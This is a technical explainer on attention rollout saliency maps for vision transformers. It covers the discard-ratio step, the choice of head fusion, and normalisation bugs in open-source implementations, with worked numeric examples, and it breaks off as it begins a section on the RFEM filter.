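# Removing weak attention from transformer saliency maps: how the discard ratio works and what the maps explain

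## Vision transformers, attention matrices and attention rollout

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and passes them through a series of layers in which the squares exchange information. Each attention weight is the share that one square draws from another. Attention rollout combines these weights into a saliency map, a heatmap that scores each region of the image for its supposed importance. Rollout maps take little compute, but they are often hazy, with middling scores over most of the picture. A common variant therefore sets the weakest attention weights in every layer to zero first. The share of weights removed is called the discard ratio. The resulting maps usually look sharper, but whether they explain the model better depends on what rollout measures.

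### From an image to an attention matrix

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer by applying the transformer, until then used mainly for text, to images with few changes. A typical input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which the model cuts into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these values into a vector, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The patch is then called a "token", the term for one item in a transformer's input sequence.

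The model puts an extra token, called CLS (short for "class"), in front of the 196 patch tokens. The CLS token starts out identical for every image and picks up information from the patches layer by layer. The classifier receives only its final state, so anything in the image that affects the prediction has to reach the CLS token. This is why rollout maps show what flows into that token. Some vision transformers average the final patch tokens instead, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this works about as well with a suitable learning rate.

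The smallest of their models, ViT-Base, has 12 layers. Each contains an attention step and then an MLP block, a small network that processes every token separately. In the attention step, learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The match between token i's query and token j's key sets how much i draws on j, and j's value is the content that i receives. With the queries and keys stacked into tables Q and K, and d the length of one query, the weights are

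A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d).

Softmax makes every number positive and each row sum to 1. Token i's output is then the average of all the value vectors, weighted by row i of A.

The table A is the attention matrix. It has one row and one column for each of the 197 tokens, which makes 38,809 entries. Each row sums to 1, so the average entry is about 0.005 and a weight of 0.04 is strong. Each of ViT-Base's 12 layers repeats the computation in 12 parallel "heads" with separate learned matrices, so a single image produces 144 attention matrices.

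### Why one layer does not point back to the image

By the last layer, the token that began as patch 50 also carries information from other patches, because eleven earlier layers have mixed them. Overlaying the last layer's CLS row on the image ignores this mixing. The mixing is extensive. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the average distance attention spans in the image grows with depth, until most heads in the second half of the network spread their weights widely.

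In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) showed how this affects interpretation, using a small six-layer language model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared these changes with the CLS token's attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. In the sentences they plotted, the weights above layer three were almost uniform.

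### Deriving attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema trace the attention weights back through the layers to the input. The first step, called head fusion, combines each layer's heads into one matrix. Abnar and Zuidema take the mean of the heads. Other versions take the largest or smallest value at each position, so the rows no longer sum to 1 and need rescaling.

Next comes the residual connection. A transformer layer adds the output of attention to a token's old vector and does not overwrite it. If V stands for the token vectors entering a layer, the vectors after attention are V + AV, or (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of A + I sum to 2, so halving restores the total:

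Â = 0.5A + 0.5I.

What remains is to chain the layers. If the CLS token takes a share of 0.3 from one patch in layer 2, and that patch took 0.4 from another in layer 1, then this path carries 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The total from one token to another is the sum over all such paths. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes this sum out for three tokens and two layers, and it is exactly the product of a row and a column. Summing over paths is therefore matrix multiplication, and for L layers the rollout matrix is

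R = Â(L) · Â(L−1) · … · Â(1).

An invented case with a CLS token and two patches, one of a bird and one of grass, shows the effect. These are the attention weights before the residual step:

| Token doing the drawing | from CLS | from bird | from grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS, layer 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bird, layer 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Grass, layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| CLS, layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

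In layer 2 alone, the CLS token gives grass three times as much attention as bird. But in layer 1, most of the grass token's attention input came from the bird patch. With the residual included, the CLS row of layer 2 becomes 0.6 for CLS, 0.1 for bird and 0.3 for grass. The bird patch reaches the CLS token through the CLS token's own earlier state (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12), directly (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08) and through the grass token (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12), for a total of 0.32. The total for grass is 0.295, so rollout reverses the order and places bird slightly above grass.

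To draw the map, the software takes the CLS row of R, drops the CLS token's own entry, arranges the other 196 numbers in the 14 by 14 grid and enlarges it to the size of the image. *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Roy Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) gives working code for the whole procedure, with each later layer multiplying from the left. The order of multiplication matters. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf) writes the product starting from block 1, but it numbers the blocks backwards from the output, so the order is the same. It also skips the halving, which in plain rollout only multiplies the whole map by a constant.

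On the verb task, rollout did much better than raw attention, with a correlation of 0.71 against 0.29 in the last layer. For a second language model, which judged the sentiment of film reviews, Abnar and Zuidema compared the weights with input gradients, another measure of importance, and found correlations of only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Researchers still applied rollout to images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it for their illustrations, and *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) still prefers it to last-layer attention because it accounts for the flow through all the layers.

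### What rollout leaves out

Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and residual, but measurements contradict this. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) separated each attention block's output into the part from other tokens and the part from the token itself. Under rollout's formula, other tokens would supply about 48%. The measured average was 19% in the language model BERT and 16% in its relative RoBERTa, with individual values from under 2% to over 70%.

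A fixed split fits vision transformers no better than it fits those text models. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compares the size of the vector on the residual path with the size of what each block adds to it. In the first half of the network, the residual path dominates for the CLS token, while the patch tokens change a good deal. The pattern reverses in the second half, so no single constant could be right for both kinds of token at every depth.

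Rollout also leaves out the value vectors. A token can receive a large weight and still contribute almost nothing if its transformed value vector is close to zero. Kobayashi et al. (2020) found in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that BERT gives very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but that the token's transformed value vectors are small enough to cancel most of the effect. Rollout leaves out the MLP blocks as well. They don't move information between tokens, but they can amplify, suppress or rewrite what a token has collected, and these changes don't appear in the attention matrices.

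Two more omissions matter for anyone who wants to explain a particular prediction. Attention weights are never negative, so rollout cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Chefer and colleagues point out that contributions which ought to cancel can instead add up to a high score. Nor does the class enter the formula anywhere. For a photograph with an elephant and a zebra, rollout gives one map, whichever animal the question is about. (Gradient attention rollout, which first multiplies the attention by the gradient of a chosen class score, is an attempt to fix this.)

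Rollout is calculated from attention weights that the model uses. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, consider this an advantage over methods that reconstruct importance from outside the model, but they concede that averaging heads and multiplying layers "is not what the model computes during inference". Abnar and Zuidema also urged caution, citing the "many simplifying assumptions" they had made.

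### Why the maps look diffuse

The maps are hazy partly because of the heads. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, observe that some heads produce nearly flat maps, and that averaging these with the others dilutes the strong signals. *GMAR* (2025) also criticises treating all heads equally. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, measured the entropy of attention in the last layer of a model trained with DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabelled images. On a scale where 1 means perfectly uniform attention, single heads averaged 0.88 and the map averaged across heads scored 0.93, so averaging made already diffuse attention more diffuse. On a grid of 196 patches, those values would match an even spread over roughly 106 and 133 patches.

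Multiplying the attention matrices adds to the problem. Each score in the rollout matrix is a weighted average of the scores that the same patch had one layer below, so a patch's highest score can't rise and its lowest can't fall from one layer to the next. The rows therefore become more alike. A patch keeps a high score in the CLS row mainly when many tokens attend to it over many layers, which may have little to do with the class.

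Weak weights also add up to a large total. Suppose ten patches each receive 0.04 of a row. The other 187 tokens then receive only about 0.003 each, but together they hold 0.6 of the row. Discarding weak entries assumes that this 0.6 is noise. Ayyar and colleagues make a related assumption but use a different filter, which they apply to each head's map after the multiplication rather than inside each layer before it. They argue that strong, infrequent values are more likely to mark important regions than background. This is a reasonable guess, but differences in the size of value vectors are enough to make it wrong in a given case.

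### Faithfulness and plausibility

A sharper map can be more plausible, more faithful, or both. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An image heatmap is plausible if it highlights a region that people consider relevant, and faithful if the prediction depends on that region.

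Attention rollout can highlight a region that barely affects the prediction, because it uses only the attention weights and ignores the value vectors. Suppose a classifier separates ferries from fishing boats, and nearly all the ferry photographs in its training set came from one harbour camera that prints the date in a corner. The network has learned to recognise the date stamp. On a new ferry picture, the CLS token gives large weights to the hull, where the value vectors are short and partly cancel, and small weights to the stamp, where they are long. Rollout therefore highlights the hull, and discarding the weakest entries removes the stamp and makes the hull stand out more. Most people would approve of this map, although painting the hull grey lowers the ferry probability only from 0.97 to 0.95, and covering the stamp lowers it to 0.30.

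The surviving region in that example is meaningful, but the prediction hardly depends on it. For maps made with a discard ratio, these two claims need separate evidence. Agreement with object outlines or human gaze is evidence only that the region is meaningful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only plausibility, as does comparison with human labels, because both assume a view of what the model ought to use. Showing whether the prediction depends on the region requires a test on the model itself, such as erasing the region and checking whether the output changes.

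Something close to the ferry case occurs in real networks. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied DINOv2 models with a few spare "register" tokens, which earlier researchers had added partly to clean up the attention maps. The maps did become cleaner, and in the small models they also matched what the CLS token was computing. But in one example from the largest model, the information that the CLS token gathered from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the layer's full output, so the two were practically unrelated. Lappe and Giese looked at last-layer attention, not rollout, and they say that not every image gives such an extreme result.

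Faithfulness is also the harder of the two to measure, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any heatmap to pass every test, and they argue for asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

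## The discard step in code and in numbers

Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout keeps every attention weight, however small. Jacob Gildenblat added the discard step in vit-explain, a small open-source package for vision transformers. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) dates the accompanying blog post to December 2020, two months after the vision transformer appeared.

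In *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, the package's documentation, Gildenblat lists the discard step under "Tricks and Tweaks" and writes that it "removes noise by keeping the strongest attentions". Gildenblat treats small weights as noise without testing that assumption, and supports the step with example heatmaps at different ratios. Gildenblat adds, again based on example pictures, that taking the minimum over the heads, or the maximum combined with discarding, seems to work better than taking the mean. Later users adopted the aim along with the code. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024), which used a ratio of 0.8, credits the step with making the maps crisper and easier to interpret.

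### The procedure, step by step

The code starts with the attention matrices of one image, ordered from the first layer to the last, and with a running product that begins as the identity matrix. By default it loads DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer whose attention matrices have the same 197 rows and columns as ViT-Base's. For every layer, the code then does the following:

1. It fuses the heads into one matrix by taking the mean, maximum or minimum at each position.
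2. It flattens the matrix, laying the rows end to end in a single list of 38,809 numbers. Position 0 holds the weight that the CLS token gives to itself, positions 1 to 196 hold the weights it gives to the patches, and position 197 begins the first patch's row.
3. It multiplies the length of the list by the discard ratio, rounds down, and sets that many of the smallest entries to zero. At a ratio of 0.9, this removes 34,928 entries and leaves 3,881.
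4. It adds the identity matrix for the residual connection and halves the result.
5. It divides by the row sums, with the aim of making each row sum to 1 again.
6. It multiplies the running product by the new matrix from the left.

After the last layer, the code takes the map from the CLS row, as in plain rollout, and divides it by its largest value.

The order of the first and third steps affects which weights survive. Suppose one of twelve heads gives a patch a weight of 0.09 and the other eleven give it 0.001 each. The mean is 0.0084, the maximum 0.09 and the minimum 0.001. If the cutoff in that layer is 0.01, the patch survives only under maximum fusion. A weight that is strong in a single specialised head can be discarded as noise because the code averages the heads before it filters.

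The identity matrix is added after the discarding, so a token's link to its own earlier state is kept at any ratio, and its share of the row grows as other weights are removed. Suppose that only the ten patch weights of 0.04 survive in the earlier example row. After adding the identity and halving, each patch entry is 0.02, the token's own entry is 0.5, and the row sums to 0.7. Dividing by 0.7 raises each patch to about 0.029 and the token's own share to 71%, compared with about 50% in plain rollout. Kobayashi and colleagues measured a self-share well above half in language models, so the shift is in a realistic direction, but its size depends on how many of the row's weights cleared the cutoff, not on how much the residual path really carries.

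The last division sets the highest score in every map to 1, so a map in which the patches together hold 5% of the CLS row can look as intense as one in which they hold 60%. The colours show how the patches rank within one image, but not how much the CLS token drew from the patches overall. If discarding removes every path from the patches to the CLS token, the code divides zero by zero and produces no usable map.

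### One cutoff for the whole layer

The code ranks all 38,809 entries of a layer together. A ratio of 0.9 therefore leaves an average of 19.7 entries per token, but some tokens may keep many more, or none.

In an invented layer, 100 tokens each give a weight of 0.02 to 39 others, while the other 97 tokens spread their attention evenly, at about 0.005 per token. The first group has 3,900 strong entries, slightly more than the 3,881 that can survive, so the discard step removes every entry in the 97 even rows. After the identity is added and the result normalised, those 97 tokens draw only on themselves in that layer. A separate cutoff for each row would have kept every token's 20 largest entries.

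The CLS token's row matters most because the map is taken from it. If the CLS token spreads its attention widely in some layer while the patches attend sharply, the cutoff can remove all of the CLS token's attention to the patches in that layer. The layer can then affect the final map only through patches that the CLS token attends to in later layers.

One argument for the shared cutoff is that a token that attends evenly to the whole image is not selecting anything, so a map of selected regions loses little without it. But uniform attention still gives the token the average of all the value vectors, which could carry the overall colour or texture of a scene. A classifier that separates beaches from forests might rely on that information, and the discard step would treat it as noise because no single patch supplies much of it.

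With mean fusion, the cutoff cannot be higher than about 0.051. Each of the 197 rows sums to 1, so the whole matrix sums to 197, and the 3,881 entries that are kept cannot all exceed 197 / 3,881. The actual cutoff depends on the image and the layer, so the same ratio can remove weights of very different sizes in different layers.

### The exemption for the class token

According to a comment in the code, the discard step drops the lowest attention weights but not the class token. In the usual version, the line below the comment removes position 0 from the list of entries to be zeroed. Position 0 holds only the weight from the CLS token to itself, so the 196 weights from the CLS token to the patches and the 196 from the patches to the CLS token can still be zeroed.

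Protecting the one entry, the CLS token's attention to itself, makes little difference. The next step adds the identity matrix, which has a 1 at the same position, so the CLS token keeps its own earlier state with or without the exemption. A reader of the comment would expect the code to keep the weights from the CLS token to the patches, because they bring image content into the token that the classifier reads.

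Two later versions of the code lost even this small exemption. Orobix's *vit_explainability*, a module in the company's Quadra library, has the comment but no line that spares any entry. *AttentionRollout*, in the explanation toolkit PnPXAI, saves the first entry before the discard step and writes it back afterwards, but the saved value is a PyTorch view, which shares the entry's memory, and not a copy. When the code sets the entry to zero, the saved value also becomes zero, so writing it back changes nothing.

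### Row sums applied to columns

The normalising step contains a more consequential error. In copies of vit-explain, the line often reads `a = a / a.sum(dim=-1)`, where `a` is the matrix after adding the identity and halving. This divides column j by the sum of row j, although it appears to divide each row by its own sum.

Two PyTorch conventions combine to produce this. According to PyTorch's *torch.sum*, summing along a dimension removes it from the result unless the programmer sets `keepdim=True`, so the 197 row sums come back as a plain list, with nothing to mark them as belonging to rows. Under the rule in PyTorch's *Broadcasting semantics*, dividing arrays of different shapes lines up those shapes from the last dimension backwards. The last dimension of a matrix runs across its columns, so each sum is matched to a column instead of a row. This would cause an error if the matrix had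 unequal numbers of rows and columns, but an attention matrix is square, so the code runs without one.

However, it runs on only one image at a time. With a batch of eight, PyTorch would try to match a dimension of 8 with one of 197 and stop with an error. Orobix's version handles batches by inserting an extra dimension with `unsqueeze(1)`. This avoids the error but puts the dimension in the wrong place, so the code still divides columns by row sums. `unsqueeze(-1)` would divide each row by its own sum, as `keepdim=True` does in PnPXAI's version.

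In plain rollout with mean fusion, the mistake has no effect. According to the documentation of PyHealth, a library for medical prediction models, every layer's matrix in that case already has rows that sum to 1, so the line divides everything by 1. Discarding breaks this condition. So does maximum fusion, even at a discard ratio of zero, because a row of maxima over twelve heads can sum to anything from 1 to 12. Minimum fusion usually gives rows that sum to less than 1. The mistake therefore does have an effect at the settings Gildenblat recommends.

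A case with one layer and two patches is small enough to work by hand. With a discard ratio of 0.6, the code selects the five smallest of the nine entries (0.6 × 9 = 5.4, rounded down): 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.32 and 0.33. The 0.10 is the CLS token's weight to itself, which is exempt, so the code keeps it. Each group of three numbers below gives the weights to the CLS token, patch 1 and patch 2, in that order.

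| Token doing the drawing | Attention | After discarding | After adding the identity and halving | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.10, 0.46, 0.44 | 0.10, 0.46, 0.44 | 0.55, 0.23, 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Patch 1 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0, 0.90, 0 | 0, 0.95, 0 | 0.95 |
| Patch 2 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.35, 0, 0 | 0.175, 0, 0.50 | 0.675 |

Correct row normalisation divides the CLS row by 1.00, so patch 1 scores 0.23 and patch 2 scores 0.22. Patch 1 is slightly ahead, as it was in the original attention weights. The faulty line divides patch 1's score by 0.95 and patch 2's by 0.675, which gives 0.242 and 0.326. After the final division by the maximum, the correct map shows patches 1 and 2 at 1.00 and 0.96, while the faulty map shows them at 0.74 and 1.00, incorrectly putting patch 2 well ahead.

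The faulty version is also wrong without the exemption. The CLS row then sums to 0.95, and correct normalisation gives 0.242 and 0.232. The faulty version still gives 0.242 and 0.326, because the CLS row's sum affects only the CLS column.

Patch 2 gained because its own attention was spread out. If a token keeps a total attention of k after the discard step, its row sums to (1 + k) / 2 under mean fusion, which lies between 0.5 and 1. The faulty line divides what other tokens draw from that token by this sum. A token that kept all its attention gets no boost, and one that lost all of it has its score doubled. The faulty line therefore mixes two different things: how sharply or evenly a patch attends to the rest of the image, and how much the CLS token draws on that patch.

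Over several layers, part of the error can cancel. Let B be a layer's matrix before normalisation and S a diagonal matrix holding its row sums. Correct normalisation gives S⁻¹B, and the faulty line gives BS⁻¹. If S were the same in every layer, the faulty product would be

S · (correct product) · S⁻¹.

The finished map would then be the correct one with each patch's score divided by that patch's row sum, apart from a constant that the final division removes. Under mean fusion, this could inflate one patch's score relative to another's by at most a factor of two. Real row sums change from layer to layer, because attention is concentrated at some depths and spread evenly at others, so the intermediate factors don't cancel and the error can exceed a factor of two. Running both versions on the same photograph would show how much the error changes a real map. A quicker test of the code is to add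 up each row after the normalising line and check that every total is 1.

### Gradient attention rollout

Discarding does not make the map depend on the class. Gildenblat introduced a second method to do that, noting that attention shows which locations the network attended to but not whether it used them for the final classification. In the demonstration, the code draws separate maps for a dog and a cat in the same photograph.

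The method first runs the image through the network and picks a class score, y. It then computes the gradient of y with respect to each attention weight, which is the rate at which y changes as that weight alone increases slightly. Multiplying the weight by its gradient estimates how much the weight contributes to the score. Orobix's version averages these products over the heads, sets negative averages to zero and then discards the smallest entries. The remaining steps are the same as in plain rollout.

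This recovers some of what plain rollout leaves out. Within one head, token i's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, so the gradient for the weight from i to j is

∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ = (∂y/∂oᵢ) · vⱼ,

where oᵢ is that output and vⱼ is token j's value vector. If vⱼ is close to zero, the product is close to zero as well, however large the attention weight. A negative gradient also marks evidence against the class. But the gradient describes only a very small change. It can be near zero where the network is already certain of its answer, even if removing the weight altogether would change the prediction. It also treats each weight as free to move alone, although softmax forces the others in the row to fall when one rises.

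Averaging before dropping the negatives lets heads cancel each other. If one head's product is 0.06 and another's is −0.08, the average is −0.01 and the entry becomes zero. Dropping the negatives within each head first would leave an average of 0.03. Cancelling is reasonable if the heads have opposite effects on the class score, but it hides the evidence for the class that one of them supplied.

The discard ratio also has a different effect here. When the classifier uses only the CLS token's final state, what the patch tokens collect in the last layer cannot affect the prediction. Their gradients in that layer are zero, so at most 197 of the 38,809 products are nonzero. A discard ratio of 0.9 removes 34,928 entries, all of which are already zero, so the step changes nothing in the last layer. In earlier layers, its effect depends on how many products were positive before the step.

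The gradient products have no fixed scale either. Attention rows sum to 1, as do the rows of the identity matrix, but gradient products scale with the class score. Doubling a model's scores doubles the products, while the identity stays the same. If the products are far below 1, multiplying the layers gives nearly the same result as adding up their CLS rows, and the map traces very little flow from patch to patch. In that case the faulty normalisation does little harm, because every row sum is close to 0.5.

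Orobix's version also pairs attention matrices with gradients from the wrong layers. The code stores the attention matrices during the forward pass and the gradients during the backward pass, which runs from the output towards the input, so the two lists are in opposite orders. It then multiplies them item by item without reversing either. With the four layers it uses by default, it multiplies the seventh layer's attention by the twelfth layer's gradients, the eighth's by the eleventh's, and so on. All the matrices have the same shape, so PyTorch raises no error. The map still changes with the class, because the gradients do, and it may well look convincing, but the products no longer estimate what any attention weight contributed to the score.

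Eriksson and colleagues tried gradient rollout on a ViT fine-tuned to recognise dishes. On one photograph it highlighted the rice for one class and the noodles for another. Judging from example maps, they found it much better at locating food than Grad-CAM, an older gradient method designed for convolutional networks. Their description covers the gradients, the averaging and the multiplication, and refers to Gildenblat's code for an implementation, but it does not mention discarding. They also tested a version that keeps negative products to show evidence against a class. Discarding the smallest entries first would work against that purpose, because it would remove the most negative products before any others.

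Other researchers use the same name for different calculations. *BEE* (2024) defines "Gradient Rollout" as the identity plus the head-averaged products. It has no discard step, and its formula keeps the negative products. *DRStageNet* (2023), a model that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, takes the maximum over the heads and zeroes only the lowest 10%.

### Defaults in the different versions

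A ratio of 0.9 is the usual default, but the settings around it vary.

| Version | Head fusion | Share discarded | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gildenblat, plain rollout | minimum, or maximum with discarding, recommended | 0.9 in the sample code | all |
| Orobix, plain rollout | mean | 0.9 | 7, 8, 11 and 12 |
| Orobix, gradient rollout | mean | 0.9 | 7, 8, 11 and 12 |
| PnPXAI, plain rollout | minimum | 0.9 | all |
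| *DRStageNet*, gradient rollout | maximum | 0.1 | all |
| *BEE*, gradient rollout | mean | none | all |

Gildenblat's sample code leaves it unclear how gradient rollout combines attention heads. The code specifies maximum fusion, but the accompanying text says the method averages the heads.

The choice of layers can matter as much as the ratio. Orobix says it uses four layers to limit the load on the graphics processor, and that using all the layers gives the best maps. Leaving out the first six layers treats each token entering the seventh as if it still held only its original patch, so a four-layer version ignores much of the mixing that rollout is meant to trace.

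PnPXAI multiplies each new matrix into the running product from the right, while the other code multiplies from the left. If PnPXAI's list of layers runs from first to last, the CLS row of the result starts with the CLS token's attention in the first layer and then applies the second layer's attention, which is the reverse of tracing the final CLS token back to the image. The formula in *BEE* has the same order if its blocks are numbered from the input.

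PnPXAI also lets an optimiser choose from 20 discard ratios between 0 and 0.95, three ways of fusing the heads and two ways of enlarging the map. That makes 120 possible heatmaps for one image and one model, all of which would be labelled "attention rollout".

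## How the map changes with the discard ratio

Some of those 120 heatmaps will look almost alike, and others may highlight different objects. Some effects of a higher discard ratio follow from the arithmetic and occur in every image, while others depend on how the attention is spread.

### How much each layer contributes

Let m be the total attention that a token's row keeps after the discard step. Under mean fusion, m starts at 1 and falls as the ratio rises. Adding the identity matrix brings the row's sum to 1 + m, and correct row normalisation divides by that sum. The residual path therefore gets a weight of

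1 / (1 + m),

and attention gets the rest, m / (1 + m). The halving cancels out.

These weights also determine how often a route from the CLS token back to the image passes through attention. In each layer, a route either passes through attention or stays at the same token. If every row keeps the same total attention m, a route through 12 layers passes through attention 12m / (1 + m) times on average.

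| Attention kept (m) | Weight of the residual path | Weight of attention | Average attention steps in 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

In the last case, the row's only nonzero entry is the 1 from the identity matrix, so the layer passes that token through unchanged.

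The same discard ratio can give different values of m. At a ratio of 0.9 under mean fusion, the strongest tenth of the entries holds at least a tenth of the layer's attention, so the average m lies between 0.1, if attention is perfectly even, and almost 1, if a few strong entries hold nearly all of it. In a single row, m can be anywhere from 0 to 1, because one cutoff applies to the whole layer.

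The same ratio therefore gives different layers different amounts of influence. A layer with concentrated attention might keep an m of 0.8, which gives attention a weight of 0.44. A layer with even attention might keep an m of only 0.1, which gives a weight of 0.09. Plain rollout would give attention a weight of 0.5 in both. Discarding makes the concentrated layer count almost five times as much as the even one, even though it may not matter more to the prediction.

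The shorter routes also partly explain why maps at a high ratio look sharper. Each attention step averages scores over several tokens, which makes the patches' scores more alike, so a map whose routes take one to three attention steps keeps more contrast than one whose routes take six. But raising the weight of the identity matrix would shorten the routes in the same way without removing any entries, so a sharper map does not prove that the removed weights were noise.

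A small m also leaves more of the CLS row's weight on the CLS token itself, but the rescaled heatmap doesn't show this. If m is the same in every layer, the residual path alone keeps about 0.02% of the weight there after 12 layers when m is 1, 4% when m is 0.3, and 32% when m is 0.1.

### Which patches remain, and in what order

A patch scores above zero only if a chain of nonzero entries connects it to the CLS token. Raising the discard ratio zeroes more entries and never restores one, because the strongest 10% of a layer's entries are all among its strongest 20%. The identity matrix adds the same links at every ratio. A higher ratio therefore never creates a new chain, so a patch that has dropped out of the map at 0.8 cannot return at 0.9.

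As the discard ratio rises, the number of patches remaining in the map may fall very slowly. At a ratio of 0.9, a token keeps about 20 links on average. Two layers of 20 links could in principle reach 400 patches, more than the 196 in the image, so the map can still give every patch a positive score, however small. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* describes an example at 90% as a map "with only 10% of the maximal weights visualized". The 10% refers to entries in each layer's attention matrix, not the share of the image that lights up, which can be much larger.

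At a ratio of exactly 1, every patch drops out. All the layers become identity matrices, so their product is one too. Gildenblat's code then divides zero by zero, which leaves the map undefined. PnPXAI's code skips that division and would return a blank map.

Raising the discard ratio raises some patches' scores and lowers others', so their order can change. A surviving attention weight a becomes a / (1 + m) after normalisation, where m is the total attention left in its row, so it grows as other weights in the row are removed. But a patch also loses any contribution that reached the CLS token through the removed weights.

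A two-layer example without residual connections shows how far this can go. In the second layer, the CLS token attends to ten tokens at 0.06 each, and in the first layer each of those ten attended to patch X at 0.5. The CLS token also attends to one further token at 0.4, and that token attended to patch Y at 0.5. The scores are:

- X: 10 × 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Y: 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

Without a cutoff, X scores higher than Y. Discarding links below any cutoff between 0.06 and 0.4 removes all ten routes to X and leaves only Y, whereas applying a cutoff of 0.25 to the finished map would leave only X. The discard step can change the order of patches because it tests each link separately, before rollout adds up the routes. A threshold on the finished map is applied after that addition, so it can hide patches but cannot change the order of those that remain.

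The order can change even if X stays on the map. Suppose one of the ten tokens receives 0.15 from the CLS token and the other nine receive 0.05 each. X still scores 0.30 in plain rollout. With a cutoff of 0.1, only one route to X remains, and it contributes 0.075, against 0.20 for Y. Both patches are on the map, but their order is the reverse of that in plain rollout. Adding the residual connections back doesn't replace the lost routes to X in either version, because they link each token only to itself.

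The example's numbers are rather large for a real model, since under mean fusion a discard ratio of 0.9 always keeps a weight of 0.06. But a hundred tokens with weights of 0.006 each give X the same total, and a cutoff of 0.01 removes them all.

Whether removing X is a mistake depends on what X contains. A cathedral that fills the frame could well reach the CLS token over many weak routes, while a small bright sign reaches it over one strong route. Discarding weak attention would then delete the cathedral. However, softmax gives some attention even to irrelevant tokens, which is a reason to discard weak attention. *Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping* (Chung and Laletin, 2026) makes a similar argument, that pure noise in an image will still produce nonzero attention scores. If X is a patch of sky that collects a hundred of these small weights, its score of 0.30 is an artefact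 and the cutoff improves the map. The attention weights are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine whether X is relevant.

Strong weights can be uninformative too. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plots rollout for six language models and finds the attention concentrated on a few unimportant tokens. To correct this, it does the reverse of the discard step and sets to zero every rollout value more than three standard deviations above the mean of its row. If a plain background patch attracts attention in the same way in a vision transformer, a higher discard ratio will make the map worse, because the links to that patch are removed last.

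### How head fusion changes what survives

Because the code fuses the heads before it discards, each kind of fusion can favour a different patch. Take three patches in one row:

| Patch | Weights in the twelve heads | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.48 in one, 0.001 in eleven | 0.041 | 0.48 | 0.001 |
| Q | 0.03 in all twelve | 0.030 | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| R | 0.10 in six, 0.002 in six | 0.051 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

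If the ratio is high enough to leave only one of patches P, Q and R, mean fusion keeps R, maximum fusion keeps P and minimum fusion keeps Q. Maximum fusion favours a patch that gets strong attention from one specialised head, while minimum fusion favours a patch that every head attends to. For any one kind of fusion, the patches that survive at a ratio of 0.9 are a subset of those that survive at 0.8. This relation doesn't hold between different kinds of fusion, and a patch missing under one may be the brightest under another.

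The fusion method also changes m, and so the balance between attention and the residual path. If the minima in a row sum to 0.3, the residual path has a weight of 0.77 even at a discard ratio of zero. Minimum fusion alone can therefore shorten the routes as much as heavy discarding does under mean fusion.

Maximum fusion gives the residual path less weight than mean fusion does. Suppose each of the twelve heads gives an attention weight of 0.5 to a different patch, and only those twelve entries survive discarding. Under mean fusion they are about 0.042 each and sum to 0.5, so the residual path has a weight of 0.67. Under maximum fusion they are 0.5 each and sum to 6, so the residual path has a weight of only 0.14. If every row looked like this, the average route through 12 layers would include about ten attention steps under maximum fusion and four under mean fusion. Discarding counteracts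 some of this extra mixing, which may be why Gildenblat recommends maximum fusion only in combination with discarding.

### RFEM, a filter applied after rollout

Ayyar and colleagues came closest to a measured sweep when they tested their filter, Rollout Feature Explanation Method (RFEM), on ViT-Base.

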